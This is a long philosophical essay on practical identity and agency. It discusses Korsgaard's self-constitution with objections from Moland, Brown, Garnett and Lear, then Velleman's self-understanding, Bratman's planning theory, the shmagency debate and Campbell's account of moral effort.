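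The comparison with living things is better at explaining how a person stays an agent than how she changes. A giraffe constantly replaces the material of its body, but the result is always a giraffe. Korsgaard can reply that only the activity of acting for reasons continues in a person, and that particular identities are like the material. A person could then replace every one of them over a lifetime, as long as she always had enough to act on while replacing the others.

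Korsgaard also needs to explain when an action comes from the whole person, and she uses Plato's comparison between a soul and a city to do so. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, gives a modern version. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only the pundit has made a demand. If the foreign minister says the same thing, Canada has made it, because its constitution gives the minister that role. Similarly, when Samantha apologizes before she has thought about it, the apology comes from only one of her desires. When she considers the urge and decides against it, she acts as a whole. On Korsgaard's view, reason gives the final assent, as the minister speaks for Canada, but the action belongs to all of Samantha, not to reason as a true self that has defeated a desire.

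### The minister who lost his faith

*Commitments of a Divided Self* (Moland 2008) tests the theory on a character from John Updike's novel *In the Beauty of the Lilies*. Clarence Wilmot is a Presbyterian minister in Paterson, New Jersey, with three children and a shrinking congregation. One day he feels the last of his faith leave him. He can't comfort dying parishioners, and he loses his voice in the middle of sermons, as if he were physically unable to lie. Eventually he persuades his wife, his congregation and his superiors that his faith is not coming back, and he gives up the ministry. He works in a department store, then sells encyclopedias door to door, and dies of tuberculosis.

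Clarence did not do anything to lose his faith, so Korsgaard doesn't need to identify an agent who did it. Leaving the ministry is different, because he could have kept quiet and tried to carry on. On her account, the person who leaves is Clarence, who is no longer a believer but is still a husband, a father and, let us suppose, a man who thinks of himself as honest. He asks whether he could make a law of preaching what he thinks is false for the sake of the rectory and the salary, and concludes that, as an honest man, he couldn't.

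Clarence's deeper identity instead explains why he has to make some decision about his life, and why he can't stop being a minister without becoming something else. Moland accepts that his job selling encyclopedias supports Korsgaard here. It gives him a practical identity, though a very thin one, and keeps him going until he is too ill to work.

But Clarence's need for an identity doesn't determine which one he should have. Another minister who had lost his faith might stay, because he thinks of himself above all as someone who looks after the dying, and believes they need comfort more than they need his sincerity. He could make a law of that too. Either man can satisfy the categorical imperative in Korsgaard's weak sense, and the moral law may not settle the matter either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem when he discusses the choice between permissible identities.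 Clarence's honesty decides the matter for him, and it is as contingent as his ministry was.

### One self or two

Moland doubts that a self separate from Clarence's particular commitments could have made his decision. Clarence looks to his history to explain it, remembering how he dealt with earlier doubts and blaming his father for pushing him into the church. More ordinary changes also have contingent causes. A doctor leaves medicine because she dislikes managed care and wants to see more of her family, and a friendship fades because one of the friends has a new partner. Moland argues that if the reflective self is free because it is independent of the world, such causes cannot influence it. The fading friendship is especially hard to explain on this view, since nobody decided to end it.

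Moland also thinks that the division leads to a regress. Korsgaard says that the phrase "I couldn't live with myself" involves two selves, the speaker and the one she must not fail. Moland calls them the committed self, which has the desires and roles, and the reflective self, which judges them. To live up to the reflective self's principles, the committed self must understand that it has something to live up to. That takes reflection, so it must contain its own reflective and committed selves, and the same problem arises within it. Adding a third self to choose between the first two doesn't help, because it would need some way of choosing.

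The obvious reply is that Korsgaard never needed two selves. In the 1992 lectures she says that the reflective structure of the mind does not prove that a metaphysical self exists. To a person deliberating, it is *as if* something over and above all her desires were choosing between them, even if an observer would see only the strongest desire winning. If reflecting and acting are two things that one person does, the regress doesn't begin. Moland knows this passage but thinks that Korsgaard's language elsewhere goes well beyond it, particularly when Korsgaard writes of people shedding their commitments. Moland is right about the language, but the theory works better without the second self, because a Clarence who reflects with his own memories and honesty can take contingent facts into account.

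If nobody decided to let the friendship fade, then on Korsgaard's view it wasn't something that either friend did. One of them could make the change her own later, by noticing it and deciding not to call. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that much of the change in people's practical identities is not self-constitution, or at least doesn't start out that way.

Moland's other main objection is about motive. A man whose wife is drowning should save her because he loves her, and it would be strange if he did it to stop his own identity from falling apart. Chappell suggests how Korsgaard might answer a similar worry about giving to famine relief. The giver's purpose is to help the starving, and "self-constitution" describes the form of what she does, not a further purpose. In the same way, the husband can be thinking only of his wife. This seems right, but Korsgaard also says that obligation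 always takes the form of a reaction against a threatened loss of identity, which is hard to read as a claim about form alone.

### Whether valuing a role means valuing humanity

Korsgaard holds that people not only have the deeper identity but must value it. Brown sets out her argument in steps:

1. To value anything rationally, a person must have reasons to value it.
2. She can have such reasons only if she values a particular practical identity from which they come.
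3. To value that identity rationally, she must have reasons to value it as well.
4. She can have those reasons only if she values her identity as a rational human agent.
5. So to value anything rationally, she must value her identity as a rational human agent.

Brown rejects the fourth step. He imagines Miguel, a doctor, patriot and Catholic, whose new priest preaches an inflammatory sermon against euthanasia and nationalism. Miguel loves his country and thinks that his duties as a doctor sometimes require him to stop painful treatment that is keeping a patient alive. He concludes that his Catholicism is in tension with the rest of his life, and after six months he has lost his faith. He has judged one of his identities by two of the others, apparently without asking what he owes to himself as a human being. Brown adds that Korsgaard must show that Miguel couldn't have reached a rational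 verdict without asking this, not just that he would have done better to ask.

Korsgaard could ask why the tension bothers Miguel at all. His view of euthanasia as a doctor differs from his view as a Catholic, but neither role by itself explains why one person can't go on acting on both. He wants to resolve the conflict because he has one life and has to act in it, which is true of him simply as an agent. This answer shows that Miguel *relies* on being an agent who needs a workable identity, but not that he must *value* being one. He also relies on oxygen, and it doesn't follow that he has to value oxygen as an end in itself.

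Brown's second case concerns how much the deeper identity matters. Teresa, a paramedic, tells injured people that their injuries are not serious, because it keeps them calm and makes her work easier. Kant would say that she fails to respect their humanity. Brown argues that Teresa can accept that humanity has value without having to rank it above her duties as a paramedic. Korsgaard can agree with more of this than Brown suggests. She says in a note to the lectures that the more fundamental laws do not always override the others, and that her view leaves room for conflict between them. But in reply to G. A. Cohen's example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, she says that the man's obligation to be a good person is deeper than his obligation to the code. If "deeper" doesn't mean that it wins, it is unclear how much pressure he would be under, on reflection, to leave the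 Mafia.

O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that Korsgaard cannot adequately justify the critical resources people use to navigate their identities, and that this leaves her account caught between rigorism and voluntarism. If the moral law determines which identity the Mafioso should live by, his own identities count for less than Korsgaard wanted, but if he decides for himself, it is hard to see how he could get it wrong.

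To explain who acts when someone leaves a role, Korsgaard needs only the claim that people must have some practical identity but can lose any particular one. Miguel is a good example of this. The value of humanity matters more to her defence of morality.

### Unity, and the person who wants to change

Korsgaard also says that a person has to be unified to act at all. She argues that someone who identifies with each impulse as it comes, and has no principle for choosing between them, would be "a mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to act on them. Garnett replies that people can act without a general principle. He returns to Frankfurt's mother, who decides to give up her child and then can't do it. She wants to keep this child, and she wants that desire to move her now. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or think that she would do it again with another child. Garnett sees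 no reason to deny that she is acting.

Korsgaard could say that the mother acts as this child's mother, which is a practical identity. If the bond gives her a reason today, it should still give her one tomorrow, unless something relevant changes. Korsgaard's principles allow for unforeseen exceptions, so the mother isn't committing herself to very much. But this makes a principle hard to distinguish from a fairly stable desire. Garnett points out that someone can step back from a principle and ask why she should follow it, just as she can with a desire. Korsgaard answers elsewhere that the questions stop at principles that are part of what acting is. Garnett thinks this may be true, but Korsgaard's argument about the heap was meant to prove that there are such principles, so she can't assume them there.

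Even if agents need principles, some seem to unify people better than others. Korsgaard illustrates a bad one with Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk, then sees a book in a shop window and goes in to look at it. He meets his friend Neil, who takes him to a bar, where the noise gives him a headache. He goes home without drinking his beer, and his head hurts too much to study. Korsgaard says that each of his impulses undercuts the one before. Garnett replies that if Jeremy's principle is to do whatever he most wants at the time, he has followed it perfectly. A more conscientious Jeremy could also have the same evening, perhaps because his father has wanted that book for years and because Jeremy is in love with Neil.

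The next morning, the conscientious Jeremy can still see why he stopped for the book, because his father still wants it. The other Jeremy had a reason only while he had the desire. This may be the unity that Korsgaard wants, in which a person's reasons carry over from one moment to the next. But Garnett's main doubt remains, because an agent may be better off with this kind of unity and still be an agent without it. A house needs some unity to be a house, but the architect Frank Gehry deliberately made the parts of his Santa Monica home clash, and that doesn't make it defective.

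The answer matters especially to a person who is trying to change, because she is almost by definition at odds with herself. Korsgaard discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist and will inherit large estates. He expects to become more conservative, so he signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, and that he treats his future opinions as obstacles when he should be asking whether they would be justified. She also asks why, if his wife can hold him to the plan, he can't hold himself to it.

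Sometimes the nobleman can't prevent his values from changing, and he may know it. Garnett observes that even a very good person might have strong evidence that she will decline morally, and could then have a duty to limit the damage. Korsgaard replies that such a person would regard the change as a decline, whereas the nobleman expects merely to have different values. Garnett thinks the nobleman could also regard his change as a decline, without accepting Korsgaard's view of reasons. If he believes that every nobleman owes his land to his own serfs, he will think his older self is wrong to keep it.

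Samantha is in the opposite position, since she distrusts her present self and sides with a future one. *Doubts About Autonomy* (2011) argues that Korsgaard's theory is of no use to people like her. Most people are dissatisfied with something about themselves, the paper observes, and their present motives pull against the better self they want to become. The theory's requirement that they be autonomous is too general to help with anyone's particular circumstances. Its demands are also so complicated that hardly anyone could meet them, and those who fail apparently don't count as rational agents. Besides, a person who becomes more autonomous may still act as she did before.

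Korsgaard answers the complaint about failing by comparing agents to houses. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house, and someone who acts badly is likewise still acting, only less successfully. So Samantha is still an agent when she apologises. The complaint about guidance is harder to answer, because Samantha could unify herself either by keeping her resolution or by abandoning it and becoming a wholehearted peacemaker again. Chappell finds the same difficulty in the case of the painter Paul Gauguin, who left his family and went to Tahiti. On Chappell's reading, Korsgaard would say that it depends on which Gauguin he decides is the real one, the husband who made the promise or the painter who thinks it was a mistake, "if he gets the decision right". Her theory gives little account of what getting it right would involve. Korsgaard could fairly reply that no general theory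 of agency can settle whether Gauguin should go to Tahiti, and the paper's own advice, to think better and harder about what we are and want to be, doesn't settle it either.

### When an ideal shakes the role

Miguel judges his Catholicism from outside, as a doctor and a patriot. The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear thinks a practical identity can also give way from within. *To Become Human Does Not Come That Easily* (Lear 2009) begins from Korsgaard's picture of people stepping back to ask what their identities require. Lear accepts that people do this, but argues that it often leaves them where they were. His example comes from Kierkegaard, who used the word "Christendom" for the churches, customs and institutions of Christian Europe. A sincere man in that world wonders how to be a Christian, so he reads sermons and church histories and compares the sects. He may reflect well,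 but he assumes that this material has something to do with Christianity. If it doesn't, his reflection has only taken him further into the illusion that it does.

Lear developed the lectures into *A Case for Irony* (2011), which also contains a commentary by Korsgaard and his response to her. His main example of irony, which Merritt discusses in *Motherhood in Elena Ferrante's The Lost Daughter*, is a teacher who is marking papers. The teacher wonders what the point of it is, and talks to colleagues about finding a way of grading that does more for the students. So far this is ordinary reflection, because he is sure that he knows what teaching is. But then he no longer knows who his students are, whether they are the people who come into his classroom, or what it would mean to help them develop. He is lost because he still cares about teaching and can't see how anything he does in its name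 amounts to it. If he had stopped caring, he could hire a graduate student to do the marking. Lear uses "irony" for this kind of disorientation, not for saying the opposite of what one thinks.

This looks like a failure of agency on Korsgaard's theory. The teacher needs his identity to give him reasons, and for the moment it gives him none. Merritt says one might describe irony as temporarily halting self-constitution, but that Lear means something more disturbing. The teacher discovers that he never really knew what he was doing, and he still doesn't know.

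Korsgaard's theory allows a more favourable description of the teacher's halt. People *value* themselves under their practical identities, so being a teacher, in her sense, involves an ideal of teaching as well as a job. She also says that a further stretch of reflection requires a further stretch of endorsement. The teacher has reached a question that his earlier answers don't cover, and he can't honestly endorse his work until he has a better answer. On this description, he halts because he takes seriously the need for reasons that makes him an agent.

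Lear would doubt that reflection deserves the credit. People fall out of love, he says, and then give themselves reasons why it failed. An illusion may fade in the same way, and its contradictions look like reasons for giving it up only afterwards. Clarence fits this pattern, since he lost his faith first and searched for the reasons later. Korsgaard can accept that order of events in many cases. Clarence may still be right to leave the pulpit, however he lost his faith. The inhabitants of Christendom are a more serious problem for her, because the illusion has supplied the standards they would use to decide what to endorse, and stepping back again won't necessarily give them better ones.

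Some apparent cases of irony are probably less mysterious than Lear's. Declercq (2020), in *Irony, Disruption and Moral Imperfection*, objects that disruption often comes from incompatible values. A teacher who cares about both honesty and encouragement may feel lost when an honest grade will crush a student who needs encouragement. He knows what good teaching involves but can't do all of it. Korsgaard can treat this as a conflict like Miguel's, though it arises inside a single role.

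Merritt thinks Lear needs Korsgaard's idea that all practical thinking involves an interest in one's own agency, which explains why the teacher's confusion feels like losing the ground beneath him. But she thinks he should give up Korsgaard's idea that all reasons come from practical identities. When Merritt visits an art museum, she says, the paintings give her a reason to go, and saying that the reason comes from her identity as an art lover gets the emphasis wrong. The same seems true of the teacher. If his reasons came only from his conception of himself as a teacher, it would be hard to explain how that conception could have missed the point of teaching. This is easier to explain if the students themselves give him reasons, including some that his idea of the job left out.

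Lear distinguishes the experience of irony from the capacity to bring it about, and both from what he calls ironic existence, which is using that capacity well, at the right time, in the course of a human life. He does not think being at a loss is an achievement in itself. The experience happens to the teacher, much as the loss of faith happened to Clarence, and while it lasts he can't exercise his agency as a teacher. He exercises it in what he does next, whether he goes back to marking the papers as he always has or lets the question change how he teaches.

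## Agency defined by an aim or by planning: Velleman and Bratman

Korsgaard thinks that a person must value her own humanity to value anything else. David Velleman and Michael Bratman require less of an agent. Each describes something that agents do whatever they value, and argues that a person's actions are her own when they result from it.

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman objected that the usual causal explanation of action leaves out the agent. In that explanation, a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes a movement, but he complained that nobody does anything. He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, until they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had built up over the previous weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and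 that this decision made his replies hurtful. A desire and a decision caused what he said, but it seems to him that his resentment was speaking, rather than he himself.

An agent normally considers her motives and sides with the ones that give her better reasons. Velleman looked for a mental state that could play this role, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. The state has to be what drives her assessment of her motives, because if she could step back and assess it too, the role would belong to whatever drove that assessment. She can try to question even the desire to act in accordance with reasons, but she would be looking for reasons to keep it or drop it, so she would still be acting on it.

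*Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's description of his problem, "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind", and replies that philosophers should look at the agent's place in the world she inhabits. But Velleman doesn't need to say that the desire is the person. An account of how eyes and brains work doesn't leave out the person who sees with them.

### Doing what makes sense

A desire to act for reasons is no use to someone who can't tell what counts as a reason. In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) compares her to someone who has to hunt for something described only as "the quarry". She needs a more definite aim, and in most of his work Velleman proposes self-understanding. He holds that people want to know what they are doing and why, and that a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense. In his example,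 a man's interest in jazz would explain his going to nightclubs, so it can be his reason for going as well as what draws him there.

On Velleman's account, roughly, Samantha feels her face getting hot when her brother starts shouting, and she takes the feeling to be anger. She then thinks of telling him that she isn't sorry, which would make sense for someone who is angry and tired of false apologies. She now expects to say it, and because she wants to know what she is doing, she is more inclined to do what she expects. Most of her motivation comes from anger, but her wish to make sense of herself adds enough to decide what she does, usually without her noticing. For Velleman, an intention is an expectation of this kind, which comes true partly because the person has it.

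In Velleman's theory, the wish to make sense of oneself favours some ways of acting on a motive over others, but a person must have some other motive first. The theory therefore leaves open what he values, and it doesn't imply that people do as many intelligible things as they can. A man who is bored by jazz, for example, has no reason to visit a nightclub just because a jazz lover's visit would be easy to understand.

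Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, objects that acting in accordance with one's awareness of one's strongest motives is not genuine self-determination. If Samantha only discovers her motives and then does what they would lead one to expect, she seems to foresee her actions without determining them. Velleman can answer that her motives often make sense of more than one action. She is angry but also wants the shouting to stop, so she could make sense of either refusing or apologizing, and what she expects herself to do affects what she does. This gives her some control over what she becomes, though only within the range of motives she already has.

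### The bad speller and the smoker

Velleman found an early version of his idea in the psychologist Prescott Lecky's book *Self-Consistency* (1945). Lecky described an intelligent student who does well in harder subjects but can't learn to spell, despite years of tutoring. According to Lecky, the student accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller, and he now misspells words because doing so fits his idea of himself, which is also why he refuses to be a thief. Velleman thinks Lecky exaggerated, since many other things affect how people spell, but he hopes that something like this is true.

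The student's wish to make sense of himself doesn't depend on whether he values spelling, so he could keep it even if he came to value entirely different things. But as long as he thinks of himself as a poor speller, the wish makes it harder for him to learn to spell. Similarly, Samantha and everyone else would expect her to apologize, so the first time she refuses, she has to do something she will find harder to understand.

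Velleman largely accepts this consequence. He disagrees with Kant's claim that immoral action is always contrary to practical reason, because people's particular interests and commitments can give them reason to act immorally. Such a person can still rise above the characteristics that define her, but Velleman thinks this always involves some irrationality.

However, a person can also make sense of herself by changing her idea of who she is. Samantha may think she doesn't mind taking the blame, yet slam the kitchen door after every apology and lie awake composing replies. She will understand herself better once she admits that she minds a great deal, and refusing to take the blame will then start to make sense. This helps only if there is something for her to discover. The other Samantha, who really doesn't mind taking unfair blame, already has an accurate and coherent picture of herself,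 so her wish to understand herself gives her no reason to change it.

A smoker who wants to quit might try to use the same mechanism deliberately, by getting himself to believe that he will stop on Monday. On Velleman's theory, this belief gives him a new reason not to smoke on Tuesday, in addition to any health reasons he already had, because if he lit a cigarette he would no longer understand what he was doing. But he has probably believed this before and failed to quit, and remembering those failures may make the belief harder to hold.

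Velleman discusses a colleague, a specialist in rational choice, who knew that smoking was bad for him in the long run. But the harm of the next cigarette never outweighed the pleasure of it, since he could always quit after that one, so smoking once more was always the rational choice. He told Velleman that he managed to stop by not thinking of himself as a smoker. This view of himself was false at first, because he was still addicted, so Velleman suggests that it was make-believe. He imagined that he didn't like the taste of cigarettes and had no craving for them, and he acted out the part.

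The pretence changed what made sense to the colleague. A smoker who is giving up has to face withdrawal, and it is hard to continue that story without reaching an episode Velleman calls "The Smoker's Relapse". For a non-smoker, not having a cigarette is just carrying on as usual. The colleague still had twinges and shakes, but he could treat them as inexplicable irritations and try to ignore them. In time he actually became a non-smoker.

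Velleman describes this as irrational in one respect, since the colleague ignored real reasons, such as the pleasure of smoking, and acted on imaginary ones. But the colleague had good reason to start pretending. He remained able to reason throughout, and he ended up less divided because he no longer had a craving that opposed nearly everything else he cared about.

Like the woman who joins a gym, the smoker wanted to be healthy from the start. Velleman thinks make-believe can also begin without such a goal. Someone who admires a generous person may find herself imagining that she is like him, and then acting accordingly. The Samantha who cares only about peace could begin this way, if she admired someone who never backs down. She would still need real feelings for the part. Velleman used to practise Tae Kwon Do with his wife, and he found that pretending to fight off an attacker let him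 use aggression he already had. Students with little aggression could imagine the attack too, but their attempts at threatening yells were feeble.

Through make-believe, a person could begin to act on a value she doesn't yet have. But she could get just as carried away imitating a bully, and Velleman's account of how imitation works doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### What the experiments found

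Philosophers often find it hard to believe that people have a standing wish to make sense of themselves, so Velleman reviewed the psychological evidence in a paper published in 2000. Much of it concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. In the classic experiment, published in 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend an hour on very boring tasks. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, the $1 group later gave the tasks an average rating of 1.35 for enjoyment, compared with −0.05 in the $20 group and −0.45 among students who had not lied, with 20 students in each group in the final analysis. Velleman's explanation is that $20 seemed to the students a good enough reason to lie but $1 did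 not, so those paid $1 could make sense of what they had said only by deciding that they had believed it.

Velleman wrote that psychologists had replicated this effect hundreds if not thousands of times, though they disagreed about how to interpret it. A much larger test of a related design has since weakened the case. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories write short essays. Some argued against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse, and others did so with little choice. On Velleman's account, those with little choice should have changed their minds less, because they already had an explanation for what they wrote. But the two groups' attitudes afterwards did not differ significantly. Those who freely argued against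 their own opinion did, however, end up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay.

Other studies tested more directly whether people act on what they believe about themselves. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) compared schoolchildren whose teachers kept telling them they were tidy with others whose teachers told them they ought to be. Both groups littered less at first, but only the children who were told they were tidy kept it up. Grusec and Redler (1980) persuaded children to give some marbles they had won to poor children. They then praised some for giving, and told others that it showed they liked to help people. Among eight-year-olds, both remarks led them to give more marbles later, but only the second made them more willing to share coloured pencils with their classmates. Neither remark had any effect on five- and six-year-olds, who may be too young to think of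 people as having lasting traits.

These results suggest that the wish that keeps Lecky's student misspelling can also help a child to change. But children like to hear that they are tidy and helpful, so they may have been living up to a compliment. Better evidence would come from people who act in line with an unflattering view of themselves. Aronson and Carlsmith (1962) tested this with a sham task in which participants tried to pick out photographs of people with schizophrenia. Some heard repeatedly that they were failing, and then that they had suddenly started to do well. When they had a chance to redo the last set, they changed more answers than participants whose scores had stayed poor, as if they preferred to go on failing. Velleman reports that attempts to replicate this finding succeeded only intermittently.

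Velleman puts more weight on studies of emotion. Schachter and Singer (1962) injected students with adrenaline and paired each with an actor who behaved either angrily or giddily. Students who hadn't been warned about the drug's effects tended to behave as the actor did, apparently because they took their racing hearts for the emotion on display. Two attempts to reproduce the giddy half of this result, both published in 1979, failed. Zillmann, Johnson and Day (1974) had someone anger the participants, who then exercised hard and got a chance to retaliate. Those who had to wait longer after the exercise retaliated more. Their bodies were still worked up, but they probably no longer attributed this to the exercise and took it for anger. Few people would find it flattering to be angrier, so a wish to look good doesn't explain the result.

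Velleman calls his conclusions tentative, and the evidence is uneven. It gives some support to the claim that people sometimes act in line with what they believe about themselves. But his theory of agency depends on a stronger claim, that a wish to make sense of oneself plays a part in nearly everything a person does on purpose, and none of these experiments tests that.

### Plans, and policies about reasons

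Bratman's starting point is easier to accept, because everybody makes plans. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argued that an intention is a different kind of mental state from a desire or a belief. Suppose Samantha decides on Monday to have dinner with her brother on Saturday. She could rationally want both to see him and to have a quiet night in, but she can't rationally plan to do both. Once she has decided, she stops weighing up whether to go, starts working out how to get there, and turns down other invitations. She needs plans because she doesn't have time to think everything through at the last moment, and because her brother has to know whether to cook.

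Bratman calls general plans policies. He gives a special role to self-governing policies, which concern what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do. Samantha might adopt a policy of giving no weight to her longing for calm when deciding whether to say something false. She will still have the longing, and on some evenings she may still act on it. But she has settled that it doesn't count as a reason for a false apology, so she can regard the refusal as her own act and the next apology as a lapse.

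As with Frankfurt's higher-order desires, one can ask why her policies should determine where she stands, since they are only more attitudes in her mind. Bratman answers that they have this authority because they link her attitudes over time. A policy that she adopted in March guides what she does in June, and in June she remembers adopting it and expects to keep to it. In the tradition of John Locke, such links are part of what makes someone the same person over the years. Bratman adds a condition, adapted from Frankfurt's idea of satisfaction, that she must not have another self-governing policy that conflicts with this one.

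Bratman's account makes sudden changes easier to explain than Velleman's does. Samantha can adopt the new policy today, even though refusing to apologise doesn't fit the person she has been. But a policy would be useless to her if she dropped it whenever she felt like it, so Bratman has to say when it is rational to reconsider it.

Bratman first distinguishes reconsidering a policy from making an exception to it. If Samantha's brother has just come home from hospital, she can say something soothing that she doesn't quite mean and still keep her policy. Reconsidering the policy takes time and upsets whatever she has built on it, and Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits to decide when it is worth doing. Her habits are reasonable if, in the long run, they help her get what she rationally wants. She should normally reconsider the policy if a change in her circumstances defeats its point,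 but not because of a passing mood.

Temptation is harder, because a tempted person's preferences change for a while. Bratman's example is a pianist who performs every evening and is offered good wine at dinner beforehand. All afternoon he prefers not to drink, because wine spoils his playing. At dinner he prefers the wine, and afterwards he will wish he had refused it. Bratman argues that the pianist should normally stick to his policy of not drinking before he plays if he would later be glad he had and would regret it if he had not.

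So the standard for reconsidering a policy usually lies outside that policy. It may even lie outside all of the person's present policies, in what she wants over the long run or in how she will see things later. But it still comes from her own attitudes, present or future. This works well for the pianist, because he will care about his playing afterwards whether he drinks or not, but less well for the Samantha who cares only about peace. She will be glad in a year's time if she keeps her policy of apologising, but she may also be glad if she gives it up and comes to care about being in the right. Bratman devised the test for temptation, and she can't use it to choose between these two futures.

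Whether planning helps a person to stay on course also depends on her circumstances. In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) borrows Candace Vogler's observation that planning suits a society in which other people's plans are fairly stable and everyone has some resources in reserve. Someone who lives in a failed state, or is so poor that every unexpected bill disrupts her plans, may do better by responding to how things are going. If Samantha refuses to apologise once and feels unexpectedly well the next morning, she may do it again without adopting a policy. Millgram notes that people who act this way can pick up new goals when their old ones stop mattering, but are also the most easily addicted to nicotine.

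Bratman can accept most of this. He doesn't claim that all agents plan, since animals and small children act on purpose without planning much. If someone asks why she should be a planner, he can point to what planning makes possible for her. Velleman needs another answer, because he thinks nobody can be an agent without the aim he describes.

### Why be an agent?

On Velleman's view, people often fall short of agency's aim, but it is much harder to reject the aim and still act. Suppose Samantha puts a shoe in the freezer to prove that she can do something senseless. She knows what she is doing and why, so she has satisfied the aim. If she found herself putting the shoe there with no idea why, she would more likely think that something was happening to her. A critic could reply that an aim so easy to satisfy does little to guide her.

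Velleman and Korsgaard both hold a version of constitutivism. Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines it as the view that some normative claims can be justified by showing that people become committed to them simply by acting. On this view, the aim that makes an event an action also provides a standard for judging it. Chess is the usual comparison. Someone who moves the pieces without trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing, and if she is playing, giving away her queen for nothing is a bad move.

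David Enoch attacked this whole strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). A person who hears that chess players must aim at checkmate can ask why she should play chess. Similarly, if agents must aim to make sense of themselves, or to constitute themselves, she can ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim. If an agent's reasons depend on this aim, she seems to need a further reason to be an agent, and constitutivists can't get that reason from the aim itself.

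Luca Ferrero replied in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people exercise their agency when they decide to take up or give up chess, or any other optional activity, and even someone who deliberately ends her own agency does so as an agent. Second, a person can ask whether to play chess without making a move, but she can't ask whether to be an agent without deliberating, which is part of what agents do. Velleman argues similarly in *How We Get Along* (2009) that anyone who asks why she should be an agent is asking for a reason, and so already has the aim she claims to doubt.

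In "Shmagency Revisited" (2011), Enoch replied that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. If Samantha couldn't stop playing chess, she might still not care whether she won, and it isn't obvious that she would be making a mistake. Pointing out that the shmagent contradicts herself by asking her question doesn't help much either, because a philosopher can ask the same question about agency without pretending to be outside it.

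Ferrero and Velleman show that no one can deliberate from outside agency, the way someone can decide whether to play chess before starting a game. Samantha can give something up only by acting, and whatever standards belong to action will apply to her as she does. Enoch is right that this doesn't prove those standards deserve her respect, but it does mean that she can decide whether they do only while she is subject to them.

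The conclusion concerns the form of Samantha's thinking and gives her very little guidance on what to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes a similar argument in recent work, on which philosophers can derive the forms of practical reasoning from the structure of action because practical reasoning is figuring out what to do. But a form of inference needs premises, and Samantha's two possible futures supply different ones. She could make perfect sense to herself either as a contented peacemaker or as someone who insists on being in the right.

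Velleman recognises that the process he describes can lead to immoral as well as moral behaviour. He says a moral philosophy built on it would have to explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest, given that people tend to become what they think they are. Such an explanation might begin with the fact that a liar has to keep track of what she told whom and can't easily explain herself to the people she lies to. It is less clear how this would apply to a woman who tells only one kind of lie, always for the same reason, and knows that she does.

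## A self that can overrule its character: Campbell and Kane

Velleman thinks that a person who rises above the characteristics that define her is always somewhat irrational. The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell thought that moral effort sometimes lets a person rise above these characteristics, and that she deserves credit for doing so.

Campbell was a libertarian about free will, meaning he believed that people have free will and that they could not have it if determinism were true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future.

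### What responsibility requires

*Has the Self ‘Free Will’?*, a lecture Campbell published in 1957, begins with the kind of freedom that moral responsibility requires. Campbell compares acts that we would still praise or blame someone for on reflection with acts that we wouldn't. Suppose a man decides to cheat his sister, but a power cut stops the transfer. We still blame him, so we are judging his inner choice rather than what he managed to do.

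Campbell says the man is fully responsible only if he is the sole author of this choice. If anything outside the self helps determine it, he is responsible only for his own share. This condition is hard to meet because heredity and upbringing affect nearly everything people choose. We acknowledge this when we make allowances for someone who had a terrible childhood. But we usually still blame him to some degree, so we seem to believe that something in his conduct comes from him alone.

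Campbell also holds that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have chosen differently with his character and circumstances exactly as they were. Many philosophers take "could have chosen otherwise" to mean only that he would have acted differently if he had chosen to. Campbell replies that a liar could certainly have told the truth if he had chosen to, but anyone who doubts that he is to blame will doubt whether he could have chosen to. Sometimes we praise or blame people whose characters really do leave them no alternative, and Campbell thinks we should then be judging the earlier choices that formed their characters.

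### Moral effort

Campbell looks for a choice that meets both conditions by considering the allowances we make for people. A man who inherits a craving for drink has to try harder than his neighbour to stay sober. If both try equally hard and only the neighbour succeeds, we think they deserve equal credit, because we treat the strength of the man's craving as bad luck and his effort as his own. Campbell concludes that a person acts freely only when she thinks she ought to do one thing, most wants to do another, and decides whether to make the effort to do what she ought.

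He then describes this decision from the standpoint of the person making it. Suppose Samantha thinks she ought not to say something false, but she most wants the shouting to stop. While she is deciding, she can't believe that the outcome is already fixed. If she gives in, she will blame herself, and she wouldn't do that if she thought she couldn't have held out. She also takes herself to be the only author of the decision. Her longing for peace expresses her character as it has developed so far, and Campbell argues that her character can't be part of what determines whether she opposes it. He infers that the self has a "nature" that includes both its character and a creative power to shape and reshape that character.

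This inference would be sound if Samantha's character were only her strongest desire. But her character also includes her dislike of lying, how seriously she takes her duties, and any practice she has had at putting up with other people's anger. Any of these could help determine whether she makes the effort. Campbell could answer that they affect only how hard the effort will be, and that whether she makes it is still up to her. He may be right, but his claim now depends on what her experience reveals and no longer follows from the idea of opposing one's character.

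### What Campbell leaves to character

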